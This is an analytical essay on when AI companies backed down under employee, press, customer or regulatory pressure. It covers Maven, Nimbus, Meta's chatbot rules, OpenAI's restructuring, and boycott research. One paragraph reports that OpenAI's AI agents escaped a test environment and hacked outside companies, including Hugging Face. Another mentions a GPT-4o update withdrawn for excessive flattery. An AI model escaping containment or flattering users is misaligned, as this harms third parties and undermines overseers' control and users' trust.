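Microsoft was much harder on the people who protested. In October 2024 it dismissed two members of the group hours after they held an unauthorised lunchtime vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza (O'Brien's *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza* (2024)). Neowin's *Microsoft* mentions two more dismissals the following spring. In May 2025 the company dismissed Joe Lopez, an engineer who had shouted at chief executive Satya Nadella during a speech (Fortune's *Microsoft fires worker who protested company's deal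 with Israeli military* (2025)).

Microsoft fired four more employees in the last week of August. It said that they had seriously violated its policies and that the demonstrations had created safety concerns. It also accused the people in Smith's office of planting phones as listening devices. The protesters replied that the sit-in was nonviolent and that the phones had fallen out of their pockets during the arrests. Smith noted that only two of the seven people in the office were current employees and argued that the group did not represent the workforce. Within about four weeks of the firings, Microsoft cut off part of the work for the Israeli military that the four employees had criticized.

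### Meta's rules on chatbots and children

Reuters obtained an internal Meta document that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. Under these rules, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", make false medical claims, and help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Dawn carried the Reuters story on 14 August 2025 under the title *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*.

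Meta removed the passages about children from its AI rules after Reuters asked about them, according to PC Gamer's *Meta's AI rules permitted 'sensual' chats with kids*, so the company gave way before the public knew about them. This is the clearest case of press exposure working alone. Employees had not protested, no customers had left over the rules, and no legislator had seen them. Whoever gave Reuters the document may have worked at Meta, but the company was responding to the prospect of the article.

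Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the passages "erroneous" and "inconsistent" with the company's policies, and said that Meta had removed them earlier that month (*Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids*). But Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Because so many people had approved the passages, they were a company decision, even if some of the approvers had not read every line.

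Meta has not said that it was already about to fix the rules. This suggests that it wasn't, because OpenAI's executives did make that claim about their exit papers in 2024. Meta also removed only the most embarrassing material, and Stone told Reuters that the company had not revised other passages the reporters had asked about. An ordinary review would probably have gone beyond the subject most certain to make headlines.

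Meta made the larger changes after publication, when senators had joined the criticism, so they are harder to attribute to the press alone. By the end of August it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and was limiting teenagers' access to characters such as "Step Mom" (The Decoder (2025)). A spokeswoman called these steps "interim changes". Senator Edward J. Markey's office noted in a letter sent after the Reuters story that he had already written to Mark Zuckerberg about AI chatbots in September 2023. That earlier letter had not produced these restrictions, but Meta acted within weeks in 2025, when senators had a document to quote.

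Meta lost almost nothing by deleting a few paragraphs, and defending them in public would have been nearly impossible. Most companies in that position would have backed down under little pressure.

### Attorneys general and users at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it published a plan for the nonprofit to give up that control. On 5 May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

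Sam Altman told employees that the board had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, according to Fortune (2025). The attorneys general had more power over OpenAI than any petitioner because OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware, and an attorney general can go to court to protect a charity's assets. Altman had a motive to flatter the two officials, whose approval he still needed, but they had spent months investigating the plan, and defying them would have been very risky for OpenAI.

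Twelve former employees also asked a federal judge in April for permission to support Elon Musk's lawsuit against the restructuring, and accused OpenAI of betraying its mission. Less than two weeks later, a wider group that included former staff and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell published an open letter against the plan (Fortune). They called their campaign Not For Private Gain and appealed to the attorneys general. This was shrewd because former staff have no work to withhold, but they could give arguments and inside knowledge to officials who could block the plan. OpenAI reversed course within two weeks of the letter, but the investigations had been going on for much longer, so it is hard to tell from the timing how much the letter contributed.

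The reversal was partial, because OpenAI still turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must consider the public interest as well as its shareholders'. Not For Private Gain objected that the new structure, unlike the old one, would not by default create a legally enforceable duty to put the mission first, and that it was unclear whether the nonprofit could dismiss the corporation's directors. OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The nonprofit received a stake worth $130 billion, slightly less than Microsoft's $135 billion, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, promised to keep "a close eye" on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)).

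This concession could have cost OpenAI funding, because some investors had made part of their money conditional on a restructuring. OpenAI limited that risk by dropping the part of the plan that most worried the attorneys general and keeping the part that investors needed.

Users got a faster response three months later, when OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which many people liked for its warm manner. Users complained on Reddit and elsewhere, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Within about a day, Altman promised that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. He conceded that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued it, and that suddenly removing models they depended on had been a mistake.

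The protest almost certainly caused this reversal. OpenAI had no other reason to restore a model it had just withdrawn, and it restored it only for paying customers, who could take their money elsewhere. Doing so required some extra computing and made the menu slightly more cluttered.

A company's customers and its internal critics do not always want the same thing. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering, and some researchers worried about users who had grown emotionally attached to the model. When OpenAI later removed GPT-4o itself, those users were among the people who most wanted it back. In the dispute over OpenAI's Pentagon contract, however, customers and staff were on the same side.

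### Contracts that survived protest

In November 2018 Microsoft won a $479 million contract to adapt its HoloLens headset for the US Army. The headset projects information over the wearer's view, and the Army wanted it to make soldiers more lethal in combat. On 22 February 2019 a group of employees published a letter to Nadella and Smith demanding that the company cancel the contract and stop developing weapons. They complained that the engineers who built HoloLens had not agreed to work on a weapon.

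Nadella replied three days later that Microsoft had made a principled decision not to withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. Smith had already made a limited concession in October 2018, when he wrote that employees who objected to military work could ask to move to other projects. This accommodated individual objectors without restricting the company's military work.

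The protest was weak. The letter drew at most a few hundred signatures from about 140,000 Microsoft employees, no group of staff is known to have resigned, as one did at Google, and there was no secret to expose because the Army had announced the contract. The contract was also worth about thirty times what Google stood to earn from Maven, and Microsoft had publicly supported defence work before the letter appeared, so backing down would have meant abandoning a policy as well as a customer. In 2021 the Army gave Microsoft a follow-on deal worth up to $21.9 billion. Microsoft handed the programme to the defence company Anduril in 2025, after years of technical trouble with the headsets that had nothing to do with the letter.

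Google was just as firm over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract it and Amazon won in 2021 to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Employees of both companies objected in an open letter that October. On 16 April 2024, members of the campaign group No Tech for Apartheid held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, head of its cloud division. Police arrested nine of them that evening.

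Google dismissed 28 employees the day after the protest and about 20 more within a week. It said each had been personally involved in disrupting its offices. The organisers replied that some had only been standing nearby or had not taken part at all. Google also maintained that Nimbus was for ordinary government work, not for highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. It kept the contract, and in 2026 it also kept its classified Pentagon contract.

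Google's dismissal of about 50 people in a week was a sharp break with 2018, when it let employees debate Maven at official meetings. The protesters' change in tactics explains part of the difference. The Maven protesters had mostly signed letters, and an employer can more easily dismiss someone for occupying an office than for signing a letter. But Google could have disciplined the protesters more lightly, and the dismissals warned other employees.

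The terms of the Nimbus contract also made it harder for Google to leave. Israeli officials said in 2021 that the companies could not stop providing services because of a boycott, or refuse to serve particular government bodies. If so, Google would have had to break the contract to satisfy its staff, whereas it could let the Maven contract expire. Microsoft's terms with the same government explicitly banned mass surveillance, which gave it a contractual reason to cut off one unit once it had evidence of a violation. Google's protesters never had a comparable document showing that a particular Israeli agency had broken Google's rules.

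### The petition to pace AI development

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a petition by staff from several competing AI companies, but it hardly counts as a protest. It came out on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and Willison later counted 1,324. OpenAI staff contributed 394 signatures, about three in ten, according to a letter by three former employees of the company (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

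The petition's signatories warned that companies may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. No company or country wants to slow down alone, because its competitors would overtake it. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", meaning tools for slowing down if necessary. They did not call for a pause or demand anything of their own employers.

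That helps explain why the employers welcomed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it (Fortune, 2026). Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In its official response, OpenAI agreed that the world might at some point need to pace AI development (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

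Not everyone supported the petition. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg argued the same day that predictions of AI doom and centralised control were themselves more dangerous, although his own chief scientist had signed it. Other critics suspected the leading companies of trying to use regulation to change the rules now that rivals were catching up. Bosses can more easily use a petition for their own ends if they have signed it, but this one also had support from many researchers who had no authority over company strategy.

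No company is known to have slowed its own work because of the petition. OpenAI did pause its training that summer, but Altman attributed the pause to a security breach in which the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face. On 12 September he also promised independent evaluators ongoing access to OpenAI similar to an employee's. This is closer to what the signatories wanted, since outsiders can hardly help to pace a technology they can't inspect. But the promise came six weeks after the petition, and the breach explains it at least as well.

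In October OpenAI dismissed the three safety employees who wrote the letter. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had coined the term "pacing", which the petition popularised. The three do not say that they lost their jobs for supporting it, and the dispute they describe concerned contacts with outside organisations and access to an executive's email. But they worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to give outside auditors less access.

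John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. If they did, we could ask whether the petition had influenced them. So far, the companies have agreed with their employees about an action that the government would have to take.

### Pressure, cost and result

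The costs below are rough judgements, because none of the companies has published what it gave up or would have given up. The effect of cost is also hard to separate from the effect of the type of pressure. The two contracts that survived were expensive to abandon, but their opponents also had neither a damaging leak nor a regulator on their side, so cost may not be why they failed.

| Case | Main pressure | Time to response | Cost of conceding | Result |
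|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ethics council, 2019 | Staff petition | 3 days | Very low: the council had never met | Reversal: Google dissolved it |
| Microsoft's services to Unit 8200, 2025 | Press exposure, with staff protest | 9 days to a review, 50 to the cut-off | Low: the defence ministry remained a customer | Partial reversal |
| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Press exposure | Before publication | Very low: a few paragraphs of internal rules | Partial reversal: Meta removed the passages on children first |
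| OpenAI's nonprofit control, 2025 | State attorneys general | A little over 4 months from the published plan | Moderate: investors wanted a restructuring | Partial reversal |
| OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o, 2025 | Customers | About 1 day | Low: extra computing | Partial reversal: paying users got it back |
| Microsoft's army headset, 2019 | Staff letter | 3 days | High: $479 million and a public policy | No reversal |
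| Google's Project Nimbus, 2024 | Staff sit-ins | 1 day, when dismissals began | High: a share of $1.2 billion, and probably a breach of contract | No reversal; about 50 dismissals |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Staff petition to the government | About 1 day, when OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | None so far | Undecided |

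## What do studies of protest against companies show?

People remember Project Maven and OpenAI's exit papers partly because the companies gave in, so famous cases are a poor guide to how often protest works. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 protests against technology companies. Ten become famous, and seven of those succeed. The other 90 get little attention and all fail. Someone who had heard only of the famous protests would put the success rate at 70%, when it is 7%.

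The estimate is wrong because success helped to make the protests famous. All 7 successful protests became well known, but only 3 of the 93 failed ones did. Quiet successes cause the opposite error, because a company may give in early to keep a dispute out of the news, and its employees may then have no reason to publicise it. If 20 of the 90 obscure protests had succeeded quietly, the true rate would be 27%. The nine Google engineers who refused to build the air gap won a delay that could easily have stayed unknown to outsiders.

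A fair estimate of how often companies reverse course after protest requires a list of protests compiled regardless of how they ended. Researchers have come closer to compiling such a list for boycotts and street protests against American companies than for disputes inside AI laboratories.

### How often boycotts succeed

Brayden King, a professor of management at Northwestern University, studied boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. A quarter of the targeted companies gave in, according to Scholars Strategy Network's *Brayden King*, a summary of his research. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), King found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention, and that attention had a stronger effect if the company's reputation had recently declined. He had also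 expected companies to concede more readily after a recent fall in sales. His results broadly supported his model, but he emphasised the effect of reputation.

OpenAI's concession to its former staff in May 2024 fits this pattern, because it came in a week of other bad publicity.

One in four is probably too high a success rate for boycotts in general. For *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011), research assistants searched five national newspapers for the word "boycott" and found 133 boycotts with 189 corporate targets. King acknowledges that this method misses any boycott the newspapers didn't report. For example, if there were 300 unreported boycotts for every 100 reported ones, and only 5% of the unreported ones won anything, then 25 reported and 15 unreported boycotts would have succeeded. That is 40 out of 400, or 10%.

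Many of the demands were also easy to meet. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that showed a Black man with a gold Toyota logo set in his tooth. Toyota soon withdrew the advertisement and announced it would spend 35% more with minority-owned businesses. Withdrawing an advertisement is more like Meta's deletion of a few paragraphs from its chatbot rules than like giving up a Pentagon contract. Few of the boycotts in King's data resembled the disputes over military AI. The most common grievances were religious (23%), racial discrimination (13%) and the environment (11%).

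Coverage may lead to concessions, but journalists may also write more about a boycott that is already working. In his 2011 study, King left articles that appeared after a concession out of his measure of coverage, but reporters may still have chosen to cover the boycotts that looked most likely to win. Researchers also learn of many concessions from the news, so they can miss a quiet one or count a promise that the company never kept.

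Activists don't choose their targets at random, so Lenox and Eesley's *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets* (2009) examines both which companies environmental campaigners picked and how those companies responded. If campaigners mostly choose companies they expect to give in, their success rate will overstate what the same tactics would achieve elsewhere. King found that well-regarded companies were more likely to face boycotts, perhaps because they have more reputation to lose.

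Charles Eesley and Michael Lenox compiled data on more than 600 actions that campaigners took over environmental issues in the United States from 1971 to 2003. In *Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action* (2006), they argue that a campaign's influence depends on the combination of who is asking, what they want and which company they approach. Boston College's summary of research on such campaigns, *What drives firm response to stakeholders?*, reports that companies responded more to groups with more money and to requests that the public seemed to consider legitimate, and that companies were more likely to agree when a group targeted several of them at once.

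The last finding is relevant to the Pentagon contracts of 2026. A company can accept a costly limit more easily if its rivals face the same demand. But each AI company negotiated separately, and Google's employees petitioned only Google. Still, Project Maven shows that pressure on several companies is not always necessary.

### What investors notice

Boycotts rarely work by reducing sales. King explained in *Do Boycotts Work?* (Institute for Policy Research, 2017) that people keep buying out of habit, and that the boycotters may never have been customers. Customers who uninstalled ChatGPT in 2026 may be an exception, since they could switch to Claude within minutes. King also said that media attention predicts a boycott's success better than the number of people who sign a petition.

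If sales seldom suffer, boycotts must hurt companies in some other way. King distinguishes market disruption, which reduces a company's resources, from mediated disruption, which damages its image through the press. He measures the first by the share price, using what economists call an event study. The researcher predicts how the shares would have moved on an ordinary day and compares this with what they did:

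*abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)*

Here β is how strongly the shares usually follow the market, and α is their average daily return when the market doesn't move. King estimated both from the 239 trading days before each boycott. Suppose α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market rises 1% on the day activists announce a boycott. The shares should rise 1.2%, so if they rise only 0.7%, the abnormal return is −0.5%.

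King found that share prices fell by an average of half a percent when activists announced a boycott, and 0.7% for each day of national coverage if the boycott continued, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). The initial fall depended more on the company than on the movement. Demonstrations and celebrity support brought more coverage but had no clear effect on share prices. Companies that ranked high on *Fortune* magazine's list of the most admired were safer at first, but they got 4.4 times as much coverage as unranked ones. King concluded that an admired company does better to concede early.

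In an earlier study, King and Sarah Soule, another scholar of social movements, examined share prices around 342 protests against American companies that *The New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990. Prices fell about 1% more than expected over 26 days, starting 20 days before the protest in case investors heard about it early. When King and Soule removed cases in which other news, such as an earnings announcement, might have moved the price, the fall was only 0.4%.

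Protests over the treatment of workers lowered the return by about four percentage points more than protests over other issues, and protests over consumer issues lowered it by more than five points more. Returns also tended to fall further when newspaper articles were longer, but the coverage may not explain all of that difference, because a more serious accusation would probably get a longer article and worry investors anyway. The number of protesters made no clear difference, so investors seem to have cared more about who was dissatisfied than about how many people protested.

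Even a small percentage fall in share price can matter to a large company. If a company is worth $500 billion, a fall of half a percent costs its shareholders $2.5 billion, more than 150 times what Google stood to earn from Maven over 18 months. Managers might give up a small contract to avoid even a slight risk of such a loss, although there is no evidence that Google's managers made this calculation. Fear of a falling share price cannot explain why OpenAI changed its exit papers in 2024, because its shares were not publicly traded.

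These success rates, from 1990 to 2005, may also be out of date. In 2017 King wondered whether there were now so many boycotts that companies could wait for attention to move on. But business leaders appeared much more responsive to activists after the racial justice protests of 2020, according to Better Business Podcast's *When Social Activists Target Organizations*. Both observations are impressions rather than measurements.

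### When companies answer with words

A company can try to repair its image without giving activists what they asked for. In 1990 a Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television programmes it considered indecent. After two months the company paid for newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television". *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) found in a sample of 221 boycotts that companies made significantly more claims about their good works after activists targeted them. Google's AI Principles and OpenAI's new surveillance clauses went further than an advertisement because they stated limits. But a company under pressure has reason to publish reassuring language whether or not it intends to change much.

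Such gestures can still lead to wider reforms. King and his colleagues followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009, studying first steps such as publishing a report on social responsibility. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* reports that the companies activists targeted most often were the most likely to take first steps that led to wider reforms. It is hard to know how far this applies to AI companies. Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles after less than seven years.

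*Through the Mud or in the Boardroom* (Eesley, Decelles and Lenox, 2021) compared boycotts and protests with lawsuits and shareholder votes. Managers often fear that giving in will invite more demands, and *Sorting through Corporate Protest Tactics*, a summary of the research in strategy+business, supports that fear only for the most confrontational tactics. A company that had given way before was less likely to face a contentious shareholder vote, presumably because investors thought it would listen. This gives managers a reason to settle with polite critics and resist disruptive ones. Microsoft did roughly that in 2025, when it opened a reporting channel and dismissed the people who had occupied an office.

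### Protest from inside the company

Most of this research is about outsiders, and employees may behave differently. Anger can drive outside activists to act, but King, Katherine DeCelles and Scott Sonenshein found that it does not have the same effect on people who work for the organisation they want to change (Kellogg Insight, *Why Anger Gets in the Way of Employee Activism*). An employee has a salary to lose and must keep working with the people who made the decision.

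Forrest Briscoe, a management professor at Penn State, studies employees who try to change their own companies. About 90% of the workplace changes in his research came through quiet persuasion rather than open protest, according to AAWA's commentary on an article by Briscoe and Abhinav Gupta. A history of petitions and sit-ins may therefore leave out much of how employees change companies. But the figure does not show that quiet persuasion is more likely to succeed, because employees may try it far more often.

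We need to count failures as well as successes to know whether quiet persuasion or public protest works more often. For example, if 90 of 950 quiet attempts by employees to change something succeeded, and 10 of 50 public attempts did, persuasion would account for 90% of the successes but work only 9.5% of the time (90 ÷ 950). Public protest would work 20% of the time (10 ÷ 50). The real numbers could easily be different.

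Quiet persuasion by employees may also work better on some subjects than on others. AAWA traces this kind of activism to groups such as the Black managers at Xerox who organised for equal rights in the 1970s. An employer can often improve how it treats staff without losing a customer, whereas Google could not satisfy the opponents of Maven without giving up a contract. Yonatan Zunger tried to persuade Google's managers with a privacy review of Dragonfly, and Alex Turner tried with a 25-page proposal on military contracts, but managers went ahead anyway.

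*Speaking Up, Speaking Out, and Making Movements* (Kessinger, 2024) looked at more public disputes, using interviews and a database of white-collar employee activism from 2018 to 2022. Many of the activists worked for companies that encouraged staff to speak up. They turned to collective protest after deciding that raising concerns individually was not enough. Internal messaging tools let them organise quickly, which left managers less time to respond, and some managers then restricted the tools. Laura Nolan described the same sequence at Google after Maven.

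Kessinger sorts the results into losses, partial wins and big wins, in which managers accept every demand. By this standard, even Maven was only a partial win. A database that counted it as a full success would overstate what employee protest achieved.

Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan, whose work is cited in *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), connect the harms of AI in the workplace with power and jurisdiction, meaning recognised authority to decide a question. This idea fits Dragonfly, where the privacy team had such authority but the petitioners did not.

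The Collective Action in Tech archive records protests by technology workers. Such an archive can show what workers protest about and which tactics they use. It cannot give a reliable success rate unless it also includes the protests that nobody reported, and an employee who failed to persuade a manager in private has little reason to tell the archive's compilers.

### Belfield's five conditions

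The argument about bargaining power comes from Belfield's 2020 analysis. He took five conditions for successful bargaining from research on unions, assessed whether AI staff met them, and forecast whether they would continue to. Most of these conditions still hold for leading researchers, but not for technology workers in general.

| Condition | Belfield's view in 2020 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
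| The product makes a dispute costly | Favoured staff: products need constant maintenance, and consumer brands fear bad publicity | Holds for ChatGPT; weaker for military contracts, where the customer is a single large client |
| Bargaining arrangements | Favoured employers: few unions and many non-disclosure agreements | Still favour employers, though two unions have applied for recognition at DeepMind |
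| The company depends on skilled people | Favoured staff: replacements were hard to find | Holds for leading researchers, though some worry about automation |
| Demand for workers exceeds supply | Favoured staff, but the supply was growing | Holds for leading researchers; layoffs have weakened others |
| Workers are committed to acting together | Fairly strong | Apparently weaker at Google, where a much smaller share of staff signed in 2026 than in 2018 |

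Belfield was unsure about the fourth condition because nobody knew how many AI specialists there were. Estimates at the time ranged from 22,400 to 300,000. More graduates would weaken employees' bargaining power only if demand for specialists failed to keep up, and demand for the best researchers evidently has.

The conditions explain success better than failure. Belfield chose his examples to illustrate what AI activists had done, and most were victories. One was the Google walkout of November 2018, in which 20,000 employees and contractors protested against sexual harassment and helped to end compulsory private arbitration for full-time staff. He mentions that letters against work for the US immigration agencies had no such clear result, but he does not systematically compare these cases with the victories.

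Microsoft's engineers also had scarce skills and worked for a well-known consumer brand in February 2019, yet their letter about the company's headset contract achieved nothing. DeepMind's researchers were at least as hard to replace in 2026, and Google signed its Pentagon contract anyway. Scarce skills make a threat to leave credible, but managers can ignore it if they expect almost everyone to stay. OpenAI received a more specific warning, that researchers would go to Anthropic over Greg Brockman's donations, and Brockman stopped donating.

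Belfield also treated AI researchers as an epistemic community, a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and a policy aim. Such groups have the most influence early, while the issue is uncertain and few people have taken sides. He thought the researchers' window of influence "may be shrinking, but it is unlikely to close", and warned that supporters of military work might become the more united side. This was a good forecast for Google, where Demis Hassabis signed a pledge against autonomous weapons in 2018 but later defended working with democratic governments.

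An appendix to Belfield's paper goes further and treats employees as a *veto player*, a party whose agreement is necessary for any change. On this view, the Pentagon and a company's managers could not expand military AI if a large group of staff refused. Google's 2026 contract counts against this, at least for a protest of that size. Belfield also did not discuss whether the government might punish a company for refusing, as it later tried to do to Anthropic. He listed internal mailing lists and chat rooms among the activists' assets, but these belonged to their employers, and Google later closed many of them.

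## Did the reversals last, and what did they cost the people who pressed for them?

Google never returned to its old Maven contract or launched Dragonfly, and nobody has reported that OpenAI restored its threat to departing employees' equity, but much of what the protesters hoped for has disappeared. A reversal can fade when the company withdraws the policy it adopted under pressure, as Google did in 2025 with its pledge not to build AI for weapons, or when another firm takes over the work, as happened with Maven. It can also fade when managers close the channel that produced the pressure, as Google did when it shut mailing lists and dismissed organisers. The reversals on Dragonfly and OpenAI's exit terms have lasted better, although Google's protesters probably deserve little of the credit for Dragonfly not coming back.

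### Maven without Google

When Google's contract ran out in 2019, Palantir, a data-analysis company that had long worked for intelligence agencies, took over as one of many contractors. ECS Federal, the staffing firm through which Google had taken the work, stayed on and led the integration of AI. Anduril, a defence start-up, had joined in 2018, and Amazon and Microsoft also contributed.

The product also changed. Google's engineers had worked on software that detected objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir now supplies, combines this kind of detection with satellite images, radar, intercepted communications and the positions of friendly forces. It marks possible targets on a screen, helps officers rank them and match them with available weapons, and can send an officer's decision directly to a weapons system. People still approve the strikes, but the software no longer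 fits Google's 2018 description of it as "non-offensive".

| Date | What the figure measures | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Project Maven's initial funding | $70 million |
| Fiscal 2020 | Project Maven's funding | $221 million |
| Fiscal 2021 | The Pentagon's request for Project Maven | $250 million |
| May 2024 | Ceiling of Palantir's five-year contract | $480 million |
| May 2025 | Ceiling of the same contract after an increase | Nearly $1.3 billion |
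| Fiscal 2027 | Request to expand access to the Maven Smart System | More than $1.5 billion |

Planned spending is clearly rising, although these figures are not strictly comparable, because a ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend under a contract and Congress may refuse a request. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026), the budget programme that pays for Maven licences and related engineering and cloud computing was to receive $103 million in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in 2026. The Pentagon wants more than $2 billion for it in 2027 and more than $1.9 billion in each of the following four years, a total of at least $9.6 billion over five years. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary also ordered the military to make the system a "program of record", which gives it a regular place in the budget.

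The number of users has grown just as fast. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the 2024 contract was meant to give thousands of people at five military commands access to the system. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official as saying that about 50,000 people were using it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, an increase he attributed to the war with Iran. Another official said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Both men were promoting the programme, and the figure does not show how many of those targets the military would have struck without it.

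Palantir's position looks secure. In an August 2026 memo, the Pentagon told agencies to find uses for the company's software, in no-bid work worth up to $244 million. The memo did not include the justifications normally required for such awards (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*).

In the leaked email, Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, expected spending of $250 million a year. The Pentagon later requested exactly that amount for the whole of Maven in fiscal 2021, so she was probably forecasting the programme's total budget, not Google's share. If so, Google gave up less than $250 million a year, but it still gave up a share of a programme that grew very quickly.

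### Did the protest change what was built?

The protest mostly changed who built Maven. The Pentagon did not pause the project, which had more money two years after Google's announcement than when the protest began.

The Maven team member who blamed Google for civilian deaths in Kabul believed that the company's departure had slowed the software's development. It may have, but rising budgets would have made up for at least part of the loss.

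Palantir may also have taken Maven in a direction that Google would not have. Palantir specialises in combining many sources of data, whereas Google was supplying image recognition, so the change of contractor could have helped turn a tool for analysts into one for planning strikes. But Maven's first director said in 2017 that he wanted the project to spread AI through the whole military, so the Pentagon would probably have wanted a system like the present one whoever supplied it.

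Google might instead have insisted on limits if it had stayed. Its executives were nervous about the company's image in 2018, and its staff would have kept pressing them. By getting Google to leave, the protesters gave up what influence, or what Hirschman called voice, they had over Maven. Palantir's employees joined a company that openly sought military work, and they are not known to have revolted over Maven.

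The Maven protesters wrote in their letter that Google should not be in the business of war, and they never promised to stop the Pentagon. By that standard, they succeeded for about seven years, from the end of the contract in March 2019 until Google signed its classified deal in April 2026. That is a real achievement for people who wanted no part in such work, but a small one for anyone mainly concerned about what drones would do.

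Maven's more recent history suggests that AI companies are still replaceable. *The Washington Post* reported that the system ran on Anthropic's Claude at the start of the Iran war. Anthropic has since withdrawn from the programme, and the number of users has kept rising.

### Dragonfly has not come back

Google has not relaunched its search engine in mainland China, and it could not have hidden a launch. No successor to Dragonfly has come to light in the more than seven years since the engineer Colin McMillen predicted another attempt. Google could still have worked on one in secret, as it did on Dragonfly for a year and a half.

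Google's cancellation of Dragonfly has outlasted its weapons pledge, even though Google promised less about Dragonfly. In March 2019, a person who knew the project told The Intercept that staff were still waiting for Google to declare censorship unacceptable, which it never did.

The most likely reason Google has not revived its censored search engine for China is that the obstacles outside the company remained. Google still needed Beijing's permission, and relations between China and the United States did not recover. In February 2025 China opened an antitrust investigation into Google on the day new American tariffs took effect. Politicians in Washington would also have attacked any new censored search engine. Google's staff might well have protested again, but the company has had no known opportunity to find out. If Beijing offered a licence and Google turned it down, that would be much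 better evidence that the protest had a lasting effect.

### From exit papers to a right to warn

The reversal at OpenAI also helped people who had not signed its exit agreements. On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released former staff from those agreements, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign and put equity worth nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

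The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower law offered little help, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not illegal. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to forbid criticism of the company over risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity;
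- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation;
- to let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

OpenAI had already met most of the first commitment by releasing its former staff. The last was the most demanding, because the company would sometimes have to tolerate leaks, and employees and managers would often disagree about whether the other channels had failed.

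In July 2024 whistleblowers took the matter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. In a letter to its chairman, which *The Washington Post* published, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to give up whistleblower awards (the share of a penalty that the SEC can pay to informants) and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. An SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report possible violations of securities law.

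The allegation about awards was plausible, because OpenAI's exit release made people give up money from an agency's case, and in 2023 the SEC had fined another private company, Monolith Resources, $225,000 over a similar waiver. The allegation about consent is harder to assess, because the exit papers expressly allowed people to give information to government agencies. If it was accurate, it must have concerned other or older agreements. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already changed its exit process. The SEC does not seem to have announced any action against OpenAI.

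Other companies changed their agreements too, though slowly. In July 2024, after questions on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained nondisparagement terms. He said the company had stopped using them routinely and would not enforce the old ones. The OpenAI affair probably led to this, because people had begun asking its rivals about their agreements. But it did not lead every company to check its own. Google still had a lifelong nondisparagement agreement in 2026 and gave up enforcing it against critics only when its own staff exposed it.

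### What the law protects

The United States still has no federal whistleblower law written for AI workers. California's SB 53 protects employees who report safety risks, but only if the danger is catastrophic, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues describe the other state laws as patchy and say most, though not New York's, cover only reports of illegal acts.

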